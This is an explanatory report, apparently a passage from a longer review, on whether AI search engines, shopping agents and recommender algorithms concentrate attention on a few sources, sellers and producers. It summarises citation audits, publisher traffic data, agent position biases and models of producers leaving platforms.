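A streaming service's home screen shows dozens of titles, while an AI system that answers a question or picks a product shows far fewer sources or products, sometimes only one. A *generative search engine*, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Mode, answers a query in its own words and cites some of the pages it used. A *shopping agent* chooses products on a person's behalf. If the same large sites and brands took most of the places, these systems would concentrate attention more than a feed does. Audits suggest that each answer uses fewer sources than a page of search results, but that the sources vary from answer to answer.

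### How a page becomes a citation

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, describe how LLM-based search engines usually work. The engine interprets the request and, if it is complex, splits it into smaller queries. It then searches the web, ranks the results, and passes the most relevant text to a language model, which writes the answer and attaches citations.

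A page can drop out at any of these steps. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes the chance of a citation as a product, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{cited})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

where "retrieved" means that the page reaches the stage at which the engine writes and cites. A page that gets that far in 20% of relevant searches, and earns a citation in half of those, appears in 10% of answers. If the search step never finds a page, its quality makes no difference.

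Zhang and colleagues found that AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites per answer, while the first page of Google or Bing listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Grok cited no sources in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. In those cases the model probably relied on what it had learned in training.

### Narrow answers, broad totals

An AI search engine can show fewer sites per answer than an ordinary search engine and still be less concentrated overall. Suppose ten people ask ten different questions. An ordinary search engine shows each person ten sites, five of which are the same large sites for everyone. Together they see 55 sites, but the effective number (1 divided by the HHI) is only about 18 because the five large sites take half the places. If an AI engine cites four sites per answer and never repeats a site across the ten answers, the effective number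 is 40. Each person sees fewer sites, and producers share 40 places instead of 100, but those places are spread more evenly.

The audit by Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They put 55,936 queries, mostly about trending topics in the United States in the summer of 2025, to six AI engines and to Google and Bing. All six AI engines had a lower Gini coefficient across cited sites than Google and Bing, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT compared with Google alone. Gemini and Grok also cite very little, which can itself lower the coefficient because most sites in a small sample appear only once and so look equal.

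*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 37% of the sites it studied appeared only in AI answers, 25% appeared only in ordinary search, and 38% appeared in both. The comparison somewhat favours AI, since six AI engines had more chances to turn up new sites than two ordinary ones. But the AI engines also returned less popular sites more often. About 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI engines tested.

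In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) studied which sources get cited by putting 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines. They collected 26,266 different pages from 7,675 sites.

| Engine | Sources per answer | Different sites cited | Gini across sites | AI-generated share of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 3,964 | 0.65 | 7.3% |
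| Copilot | 8.4 | 3,286 | 0.49 | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 1,750 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 2,369 | 0.60 | 14.7% |

ChatGPT has the highest Gini coefficient of the four engines, which makes it the least diverse by that measure, even though it cites the most sites.

Across all four engines, the Gini coefficient was 0.68. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of citations, and Wikipedia alone received about 3.6%. Government sites received a third of the top 25's citations. News outlets barely appeared in the top 25, perhaps partly because many reputable ones block AI companies' crawlers. Three quarters of all cited sites received only one or two citations.

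#### AI-generated pages in the long tail

A language model wrote some of the pages in that long tail, which makes it less clearly good news for small producers. Allaham and Diakopoulos could read the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detection tool classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Almost all of these (97%) came from sites outside the top 25. The true share may be higher, because the tool missed about 31% of the articles when the researchers tested it on 105 from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

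A count of cited sites can overstate the number of independent producers behind the answers, because one operator can fill many sites with generated text, sometimes hoping to influence what the engines recommend. The audit did not include an ordinary search engine, so it can't show whether AI engines cite more generated text than Google does.

#### Overlap with ordinary search and between engines

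AI engines cite some sites that aren't on Google's list. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 queries like "top 10 most reliable smartphones" and compared the sites Google listed with those an AI engine cited. They measured overlap as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if Google shows ten sites, an AI engine cites five, and they share one, the overlap is 1/14, or about 7%.

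| AI system | Average overlap with Google's top ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% |

These numbers can't get close to 100%, because the lists differ in length. An engine that cited only five sites, all of them in Google's top ten, would score 50%. Even so, more than half of GPT-4o's answers had no site in common with Google's top ten.

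In 300 queries about consumer electronics, the AI engines also drew more on professional reviewers and less on ordinary people's posts than Google did. Social and community sites such as Reddit made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 41% of Google's results, 57% of GPT-4o's citations and 65% of Claude's.

Engines also often cite different pages from one another. Tannenbaum ran the same prompts through ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June 2026, and 85% of the pairs of answers had no cited page in common. A single engine replaced roughly half the pages it cited for the same prompt from one day to the next. The sample was tiny (15 prompts, all about software for tracking visibility in AI search), and Tannenbaum works for a company in that business. But he also summarizes a study of 11,500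 queries by Grossman and others, which found an average overlap below 20% among Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini.

This disagreement helps diversity as long as people use several engines and the engines remain different. If nearly everyone used one engine, almost no one would benefit from the variety between engines.

### How many different claims do chatbots make?

Twenty sources that all support the same three facts give a reader little variety. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore measured the claims in the answers instead of the sources behind them. They tested 27 AI systems released between late 2022 and 2025, in four steps:

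1. They combined 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons or the Berlin Wall, with 200 templates, such as a request for an essay. This produced 1.7 million responses.
2. A language model split the responses into 70 million separate claims.
3. A second model checked whether pairs of claims implied each other, and the researchers grouped those that did as one claim.
4. For each topic they calculated the effective number of claims from the entropy, $e^{H}$, the same measure that can be used for producers.

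Equal-sized samples would underestimate how much more varied one system is than another, because many of the varied system's claims are rare and appear only after a lot of sampling. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each system's full range of claims they had seen, then cut the samples down to the same level of completeness.

Answers have become more varied over time in every model family except Qwen, with the biggest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots are steadily converging on a few standard statements. But no system was as diverse as ordinary web search, for which the researchers took up to 40 of Google's top pages per topic. Search averaged 3,110 effective claims, about 19% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse system. The real gap is probably larger because the sample of web pages was less complete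 than the other samples.

Giving a model retrieved web pages raised the average from about 940 effective claims to nearly 1,600. Larger models made fewer distinct claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same standard material.

Retrieval helped more with topics linked to the United States than with those linked to many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US. For five of eight countries, the models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia. A higher total can therefore still leave out some countries' own accounts of their history.

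False claims raise the measured diversity just as true ones do. Few people read 40 web pages or ask a chatbot the same thing 200 ways, so the 19% describes what a whole population might come across rather than what one person sees.

One person sees much less variety by default. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, given prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist, models named on average only about two to four different people in ten attempts. When the researchers asked for variety, every model produced more valid names, so some of the narrowness comes from how the systems answer by default rather than from a lack of knowledge. Different models also favoured different answers, just as the search engines favoured different sources.

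### From citations to visits

Publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions need readers to visit their sites, and a citation doesn't guarantee a visit. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, even though a session can contain several questions and so has more chances to produce a visit. But many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter, which could explain some of the gap.

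The visits that ChatGPT does send go to a different mix of sites than Google's. The share going to reference sites was 13 percentage points higher, and the share going to ad-funded sites was 27.5 points lower. Pooled over all households, visits from ChatGPT were also less concentrated, with an HHI of 0.0055 compared with 0.0191 for Google, equivalent to roughly 180 and 50 equally visited sites, respectively.

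Within a single household, the difference disappears or reverses. Among households that followed at least ten links from each service in a week, visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated than visits from Google. Shi and colleagues think each household returns to a few specialist sites, which differ between households. In the Spotify podcast experiment, individuals' listening also became narrower while listening across all users became broader.

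However, this evenly spread traffic is small. The sample contained about 168,000 visits from ChatGPT and 31 million from Google. For most publishers, changes in ordinary search matter much more.

#### Does ChatGPT replace ordinary search?

Shi and colleagues found that households searched more when they began using ChatGPT regularly, but by weeks 20 to 30 their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. ChatGPT may not have caused the fall. Someone who begins a new project may start using ChatGPT and search heavily at the same time, then search less once the project ends.

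The researchers got a better test when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on February 5, 2025. They compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but the researchers detected no overall change in ordinary search. It fell only among households that had searched relatively little before, by 3.7 searches a week, or about 36%. An earlier version of the paper put the average fall at 9.4%, the figure in PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds*, but the November 2026 version no longer supports it.

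The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate rise or fall remains possible. The data also end in July 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, and the effect on ordinary search may have grown with it.

Google's AI answers can also reduce visits to other websites without changing how often people search. Researchers who ran an experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries Google adds to its search results, write in ProMarket that clicks to outside sites fell mainly when the summary appeared above the ordinary links.

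### Which publishers lose most?

Traffic can fall without becoming more concentrated. If every publisher loses 30% of its visits, each one keeps its share and the HHI does not change. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb, in which US traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The starting point was the peak, in the month of a presidential election. The figures cover only the leading sites, so they don't show whether small ones did better or worse.

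Data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers, do compare the two. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives the change in visits from search engines over two years:

| Publisher's daily page views | Change in visits from search |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| More than 100,000 | −22% |

Losses this uneven concentrate search traffic. If large, medium and small publishers had started with hypothetical shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would now have 62%, 25% and 13%.

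Chartbeat's data can't show how much of this was due to AI. Changes in Google's ranking could also have hurt small sites. Total page views across all the publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, a smaller drop than in search traffic. Large publishers could make up some of the loss with direct visits, apps and email. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of referrals.

A study of individual users by Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tracked people who began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023 and found that their use of ordinary search eventually fell by more than 20%. According to UCLA Anderson Review, their traffic to the 500 biggest websites did not fall significantly, but their traffic to the bottom quarter of sites fell by 41.8%. This is the most direct evidence that chatbots shift attention away from small sites, but it predates ChatGPT's search feature,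 which provides links.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In US browsing data from 2019 to 2024, people visited a greater number of different websites each week after they started using chatbots. In a separate group of 308 volunteers, visits after chatbot use were no more concentrated on a few sites than visits after a search. The results are preliminary, and people who adopt chatbots may differ from those who don't.

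The two findings can both be true. A person who stops making daily visits to a small blog and visits three new sites once each is visiting more sites but sending less traffic to small producers. Padilla and colleagues measured traffic, which is closer to what a publisher needs to survive. On present evidence, chatbots spread the traffic they send fairly well, but they send too little to replace what small publishers are losing from search. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which studied AI Overviews and Wikipedia, warns of a feedback loop in which AI answers depend on publishers' content while reducing the traffic that supports its production.

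### Shopping agents

An engine can cite a wide range of pages and still recommend the same few brands. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of web excerpts, asked it to rank products or services, and then swapped the names of two competitors throughout the excerpts. Items moved by an average of 2.6 places for well-known brands, such as those in a list of the best SUVs, and by 4.6 for niche ones, such as law firms in Toronto. Shuffling the order of the excerpts had almost as much effect, with average shifts of 2.3 and 4.2 places. The rankings of well-known brands were more stable under both changes, which suggests that they depend more on the model's training.

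In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study what AI agents buy. The shop showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. An agent saw the page, received a general instruction to find a good product for a typical person, and chose one. The researchers shuffled the positions and repeated the test many times, so each product's share of choices approximates the market share it would have if everyone used that agent.

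The shares depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some staplers, including the Amazon Basics one, never sold.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges at random. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which a product with appeal $U_j$ is chosen with probability

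$$P_j=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

Appeal is an exponent in the formula for market share, so small advantages can produce large differences in sales. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to a product's appeal, which would raise a 10% market share to about 20%.

Position mattered even when nothing else differed. With eight identical products, each would sell 12.5% of the time if position had no effect. The first two columns of figures below show the rates calculated from the published estimates. The last column shows the effect of the shop's "Overall Pick" badge.

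| Agent | Share in the worst position | Share in the best position | Share of a 10% product after it gets the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 27% (top row, second column) | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 37% (top left) | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 20% (top row, third column) | 43% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list. So whoever orders the list and awards the badges keeps much of the power over which sellers succeed, even though no person looks at the page.

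Model updates add a risk that human shoppers don't pose. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially between products even though the sellers had changed nothing, and the agent went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. If millions of people used the same agent, such an update could shift a large part of a market's demand at once.

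Later experiments found related effects in other settings:

- **Order of listing.** In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products' other features gave little reason to choose.
- **Order of reply.** In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents dealt with businesses that sent them offers. Most models showed only modest bias towards businesses listed first in search results, but they overwhelmingly took the first offer to arrive. Second and third offers often won between 0% and 7% of the time, which rewards fast replies over good prices.
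- **Ratings and prices.** *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) covers 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Agents reacted to ratings, prices and nudges much more strongly than people do. In the most extreme case, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 81 percentage points.

The last result gives the clearest reason to expect concentration. People weigh ratings differently and make idiosyncratic choices, so the second- and third-best-rated products get some sales, but they would get almost none from identical agents that nearly always pick the top-rated product. Allouah and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, though, so their study can't show that agents concentrate sales more than people do. Their general instruction to the agents also exaggerates uniformity, because real customers have their own budgets and tastes. When the researchers told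 the agents to put price first, the agents' choices changed as intended and the badge lost much of its effect.

Agents could also widen the market by reaching sellers that shoppers would not have found. Amazon's Shop Direct, for example, now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model this possibility with three products, one of which the platform does not host. Without AI, the seller of that product makes no sales to the platform's customers, but it earns a profit once an AI can reach it. The model assumes that the agent always identifies the best product for each customer. The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested did not do so reliably. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different one about 29% of the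 time.

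## Why can maximizing engagement drive out producers that users value?

Researchers study how producers respond to losing their audience mainly with mathematical models, because platform experiments have been too short to show it. In these models, a recommender that gives every user the best match today can leave some users with much worse matches later.

### Six users and three producers

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a platform where each producer has a *viability threshold*, the least engagement it needs in each period to stay. A producer that falls short leaves, and the platform can no longer recommend it.

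The main example has six users and three producers, here called A, B and C, placed along a line of topics. A user gets a benefit of 2 from a producer who matches their taste exactly, and less the further apart they are. Users 1 and 2 match A exactly, user 4 matches B, and user 6 matches C. User 3 is almost halfway between A and B but slightly prefers A, and user 5 is almost halfway between B and C but slightly prefers B. The small number $\varepsilon$ measures how slight these preferences are. Each producer needs two users per period.

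| User | Best match, first period | Best match, later periods | Two users moved, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 2 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 3 | $1+\varepsilon$ (A) | $1+\varepsilon$ (A) | $1-\varepsilon$ (B) |
| 4 | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
| 5 | $1+\varepsilon$ (B) | $1+\varepsilon$ (B) | $1-\varepsilon$ (C) |
| 6 | 2 (C) | 0 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Total | $10+2\varepsilon$ | $8+2\varepsilon$ | $10-2\varepsilon$ |

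The myopic policy always gives each user the best current match, so it sends three users to A, two to B and only one to C. These matches have a total value of $10+2\varepsilon$ in the first period. C then leaves, user 6 is matched with B, who is worth nothing to them, and the total drops to $8+2\varepsilon$ and stays there.

The platform can avoid this by moving two users who lose little by switching. Sending user 5 to C gives C a second user but leaves B with only one, so the platform also sends user 3 to B. All three producers stay, and the total is $10-2\varepsilon$ in every period.

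If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the myopic policy earns 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later period, while the alternative earns 9.8 in every period. After two periods, the alternative is ahead, 19.6 to 18.4.

Economists call this an *externality*, because the choice harms someone who had no part in it. Users 3 and 5 together gain $4\varepsilon$ per period from getting their favourites, while user 6 loses 2. Users 3 and 5 have no reason to notice user 6's loss, because their own recommendations are fine. User 6 can't solve the problem alone, because C needs two users.

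*Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which two producers each need four users to stay, but five users prefer the first producer and three prefer the second. Matching every user with their favorite would therefore drive out the second producer. Moving one nearly indifferent user from the first to the second keeps both.

### Why diversity appears without being a goal

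Mladenov and colleagues treat the platform's task as a matching problem. If each user makes one request per period, it simplifies to

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;\sum_u\sum_c \pi_{uc}\,r(u,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_c\pi_{uc}=1,\qquad \pi_{uc}\le y_c,\qquad \sum_u\pi_{uc}\ge \nu_c\,y_c$$

Here $\pi_{uc}$ is the share of user $u$'s requests that go to producer $c$, $r(u,c)$ is the user's benefit, and $\nu_c$ is the producer's threshold. The platform sets $y_c$ to 1 for a producer it keeps and 0 for one it drops. The last condition, the viability constraint, requires that every producer the platform keeps get enough users to survive. Mladenov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, using the solution in every period gives users the highest possible average benefit in the long run.

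This objective does not reward having many producers. The platform keeps a producer only when the producer's audience would lose more if it left than other users would lose from the changes in recommendations needed to keep it.

The same rule drives out producers whose audience is too small. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. A mainstream creator is worth 0.9 to each user in the large groups and 0.2 to each user in the small one. A niche creator is worth 0.9 to each user in the small group and 0.4 to each user in one of the large groups. Creators are likely to leave if they get less than 10% of recommendations.

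Under the myopic policy, the niche creator gets 10 of the 210 recommendations and leaves, so the benefit to each of the ten users in the small group drops from 0.9 to 0.2. If 10% is a strict cut-off, keeping this creator takes 11 more recommendations. Each one lowers the benefit to a user in the large group by 0.5, a total loss of 5.5, while the small group avoids a loss of 7. But if the small group had only eight users, keeping the creator would reduce the large group's benefit by 6.5 and prevent a loss of only 5.6, so a platform that maximized user benefit would let the creator leave.

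Mladenov and colleagues also simulated larger markets. When some topics were much more popular than others, their policy kept an average of 42 producers, compared with 34 under the myopic policy. Users were better off on average, although some of the best-served users were worse off. In a related test, the number of surviving producers rose from 34 to 47 as users got less value from each additional recommendation, because replacing one of a user's later recommendations then made little difference to that user.

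### When users leave too

In that model, users stay however poor their recommendations become. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows users to leave as well, so one departure can lead to others.

Suppose two creators each need three users to stay. Users 1 and 2 like only the first creator, and users 4, 5 and 6 like only the second, with a benefit of 1 each. User 3 gets 0.87 from the second creator and 0.5 from the first. The myopic policy sends user 3 to the second creator, for a total engagement of 5.87. The first creator then has only two users and leaves. Users 1 and 2 leave too because nothing they like remains, so engagement falls permanently to 3.87. Sending user 3 to the first creator would have kept everyone and produced engagement of 5.5 in every period.

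A myopic policy can even empty the platform. In one version of the paper's example, six users each need two acceptable creators, and three creators each need four users. One creator has broad appeal, while the other two appeal to opposite tastes. The myopic policy gives the broad creator all six users and the other two creators three each, so those two leave. Only one creator remains, and each user needs two, so all the users leave as well. A different allocation would have given each creator the four users they needed.

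The total collapse depends on a strict assumption that users quit unless they get the full number of acceptable recommendations. Real users are probably more patient. But Huttenlocher and colleagues cite some evidence that departures spread. Qian and Xie (2022) found that when a star left the streaming platform Twitch, both production and viewing fell in related categories, and smaller creators of similar content reduced their effort.

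The best policy is also much harder to compute when both users and creators can leave. If only creators can leave, a fast algorithm can guarantee roughly 37% of the best possible engagement. If users can leave too, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP.

### Producers who change what they make

A producer can also stay on the platform and switch to whatever the algorithm favours. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts, where every creator may end up making sports content.

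For example, suppose there are 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans, and three creators who all make sports videos. If travel fans watch sports when there is nothing else, each creator gets about 33 viewers. A creator who switched to travel would get only 20, so nobody switches. With six creators, each would get about 17, and one could gain viewers by switching to travel. Crowding can therefore push creators into a niche if its audience is larger than their share of the mainstream audience.

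#### Payment for views

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) shows how competition for views can hurt users even when nobody leaves. In one example, a creator chooses between two items, X and Y, while a rival has only one item. The table gives each user's satisfaction with each item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
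|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Item X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose each user sees the item they like best. If a creator makes X, only user 3 sees it, and total satisfaction is 2.6. If the creator makes Y, users 2 and 3 see it, but total satisfaction is only 2.0. A creator who is paid per view chooses Y, and user 3's satisfaction is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

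To change this incentive, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose a recommender based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a reward according to each person's contribution. For each user, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the items whose satisfaction score is at least that high. If there are none, it shows nothing. The creator can now expect 1.6 views from X and 0.7 from Y, so X is the better choice. Total satisfaction is 2.145, better than 2.0 but below 2.6 because users sometimes see a worse item or none at all. In the worst cases, though, the loss to users has no upper limit under either recommender.

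#### Randomness

Platforms often *explore*, which means adding some randomness to recommendations to learn about less familiar items. This might seem to encourage niche content, but Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, found the opposite. In their model, the probability that a user sees creator $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

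where $s_i$ is how well the creator matches the user and $\tau$ is the amount of randomness. If two creators score 1.0 and 0.5, the better match gets the user 99% of the time at $\tau=0.1$ but only 52% of the time at $\tau=5$.

With a lot of randomness, a perfect match earns little extra exposure, so creators do best by appealing a little to everyone. Creators gain more from serving a neglected group when there is little randomness, because only the closest match wins a user. Hron and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations based on film ratings and music listening data. The model assumes that creators know exactly what the algorithm rewards and can produce it. It also ignores creators leaving the platform, so it doesn't count any small creators that exploration might keep there.

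#### The cost of pleasing everyone

Creators also specialize when broad appeal is expensive. In Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, each creator chooses a genre and a level of quality, and the cost is quality raised to the power $\beta$. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes differ by an angle $\theta$, all creators can settle on one genre only if $\beta$ is no higher than

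$$\beta^*=\frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

The threshold is 2 when the two tastes have nothing in common ($\theta=90°$), 4 at 60°, and infinite when they are identical.

The 90° case shows why. Serving both groups as well as a specialist serves one costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much. At $\beta=2$, that is twice the cost for twice the audience, but at $\beta=3$ it is 2.8 times the cost, so producers do better by specializing. Specialists can also make a profit, whereas competition within a single genre reduces profits to zero. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of producers, so in this model, unlike in the sports and travel example, adding producers does not by itself bring new genres.

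#### When competition does little harm

Yao and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that users lose little in total from competition among creators if the platform shows each user several options, users' choices are partly random, and creators are rewarded for engagement instead of views. In the sports and travel example, suppose travel fans value sports videos a fifth as much as travel videos. Paying for engagement then makes travel videos worth producing once there are five creators, instead of six.

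The limit on the loss shrinks slowly as the number of options $K$ grows, in proportion to $1/\log K$, so going from 10 options to 100 only halves it. The limit does not apply when $K=1$, as when a shopping agent picks a single product. It also concerns users' total satisfaction, which can be close to its maximum even if a small group finds nothing it wants.

Creators can only respond to the tastes that the platform detects. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, study *regularization*, a penalty that stops estimates of users' tastes from following noisy data too closely. Strong regularization makes the estimates more stable but can hide what is distinctive about a user. With a fixed catalogue, such errors only affect which items people see, but when creators adapt to the estimated tastes, the errors also affect what gets made. In tests with film ratings and Amazon reviews,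 the best amount of regularization was consistently lower when creators adapted.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The six-user example assumes that nobody replaces C. If a similar producer always replaced C immediately, the myopic policy would earn 10.2 in every period, compared with 9.8 for the alternative. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the myopic policy earns more as long as C's place is filled more than 80% of the time. That is conceivable on a platform like YouTube, where new creators keep arriving, but seems less likely for specialist publishers. The arrival of new users matters less, since Huttenlocher and colleagues found that a slow inflow did not meaningfully change their results.

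The platform also has to know each producer's threshold. If C really needs three users, users 3 and 5 give up their favourites and C leaves anyway. Mladenov and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the thresholds, but this means moving more users. Other methods try to estimate how much each producer gains from extra exposure.

The example also assumes that users' tastes are fixed. User 6 might come to like B after C leaves, and the engagement data would then gradually stop showing the loss. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a review of this research, found that researchers have mostly modeled viewers and creators separately, so there is little theory about what happens when both change.

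Boutilier and colleagues point out that their example also leaves out other platforms. A producer with an audience elsewhere may stay despite getting little exposure, or may leave and take some users along. If the producer leaves, the platform would lose more than the users do.

### When long-term engagement is enough

A platform could reach the better outcome in the six-user example without valuing diversity, but it would have to maximize engagement over the whole future and correctly predict how producers would respond. Engagement would also have to reflect what users value, which Mladenov and colleagues assume it does over long periods.

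Commercial platforms have some reason to use recommendations to support creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform funded by advertising. The platform's most profitable algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off without, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. But the platform can't turn all of the viewers' benefit into advertising revenue, so its choices still differ from what would be best for viewers.

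A platform that plans for the long term can also exclude producers deliberately. In *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026), a platform that maximizes long-run revenue withholds traffic from creators whose ability falls below a cut-off. Even creators above the cut-off end up with fewer followers than they could naturally have reached. Maximizing long-term engagement or revenue therefore protects producers who will later generate enough of it to justify the traffic they receive, but may exclude many others whom someone who values diversity for its own sake would want to keep.

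### Why short experiments on users miss the loss

In the first period of the six-user example, an experiment comparing the two policies on random groups of users would show the myopic policy ahead by 10.2 to 9.8. C has not left yet, so the experiment would measure the loss from keeping C but none of the benefit.

A longer test might not help, because both groups use the same producers. Suppose there are 100 copies of each user, each producer now needs 200 users to stay, and each policy gets a random half of the users. C gets 50 users from the half under the myopic policy and 100 from the other half, so it leaves because 150 is too few. Users in both halves lose C, so the test never shows the better policy's advantage. If C stayed, both halves would keep it, and the myopic half would still look better.

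Hron and colleagues explain that platforms can't simply randomize producers instead, because putting producers in separate groups would mean showing their work to only some users. Producers also take time to adapt to a new algorithm. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies reward longer-term testing internally, which would help with delayed effects but not with the problem of shared producers. Hron and colleagues propose simulating how creators would respond before launching an algorithm, but the accuracy of this test would depend on how well it models creators.

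## How can a recommender be built to keep more producers going?

The matching method of Mladenov and colleagues works only if the platform knows how much engagement each producer needs to stay. Other designs use different information. The simplest sets a target for each producer's share of attention, while more ambitious ones try to predict what a producer would do with more attention.

### Choosing an exposure target

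Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TFROM*, measure the exposure of item $i$ by adding up its positions in users' lists, with more weight for higher ones:

$$e_i=\sum_u\frac{1}{\log_2(r_{u,i}+1)}$$

where $r_{u,i}$ is the item's position in user $u$'s list, and lists without the item add nothing. First place counts as 1, second as 0.63, third as 0.5 and tenth as 0.29. A producer's exposure is the sum over all its items. The formula may be too generous to lower positions. It gives fifth place 39% of the weight of first, although Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people largely ignore an item in fifth place.

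It is harder to decide how much exposure each producer should get. Suppose producer A has six items that users would rate at two stars on average, B has three items at three stars, and C has one item at four stars. An ordinary ranking gives them 70%, 25% and 5% of all exposure. The table shows the shares they would get under four common targets.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ranking) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
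| Equal exposure | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| In proportion to number of items | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| In proportion to quality | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 8%, taken from A | 67% | 25% | 8% |

Equal exposure helps C the most but doesn't account for the size of A's catalogue or what users think of it. If the target is based on the number of items, producers gain by uploading near-duplicates. The quality target uses a definition from Wu and colleagues, who add up the predicted ratings of all a producer's items across all users. This sum also grows with the number of items, so A still gets the most exposure despite having the worst items. The predictions are also least reliable for producers with little data.

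These targets reflect different ideas of fairness. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) list four principles from the study of distributive welfare: outside rights, such as shares fixed by contract; compensation for those who face higher costs; reward for contribution; and fitness, which gives a good to whoever can benefit from it most. They place many recommenders under fitness because these systems show items by their usefulness to the user. Exposure in proportion to quality is closer to reward, and extra exposure for disadvantaged newcomers is closer to compensation.

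#### When a guaranteed minimum helps

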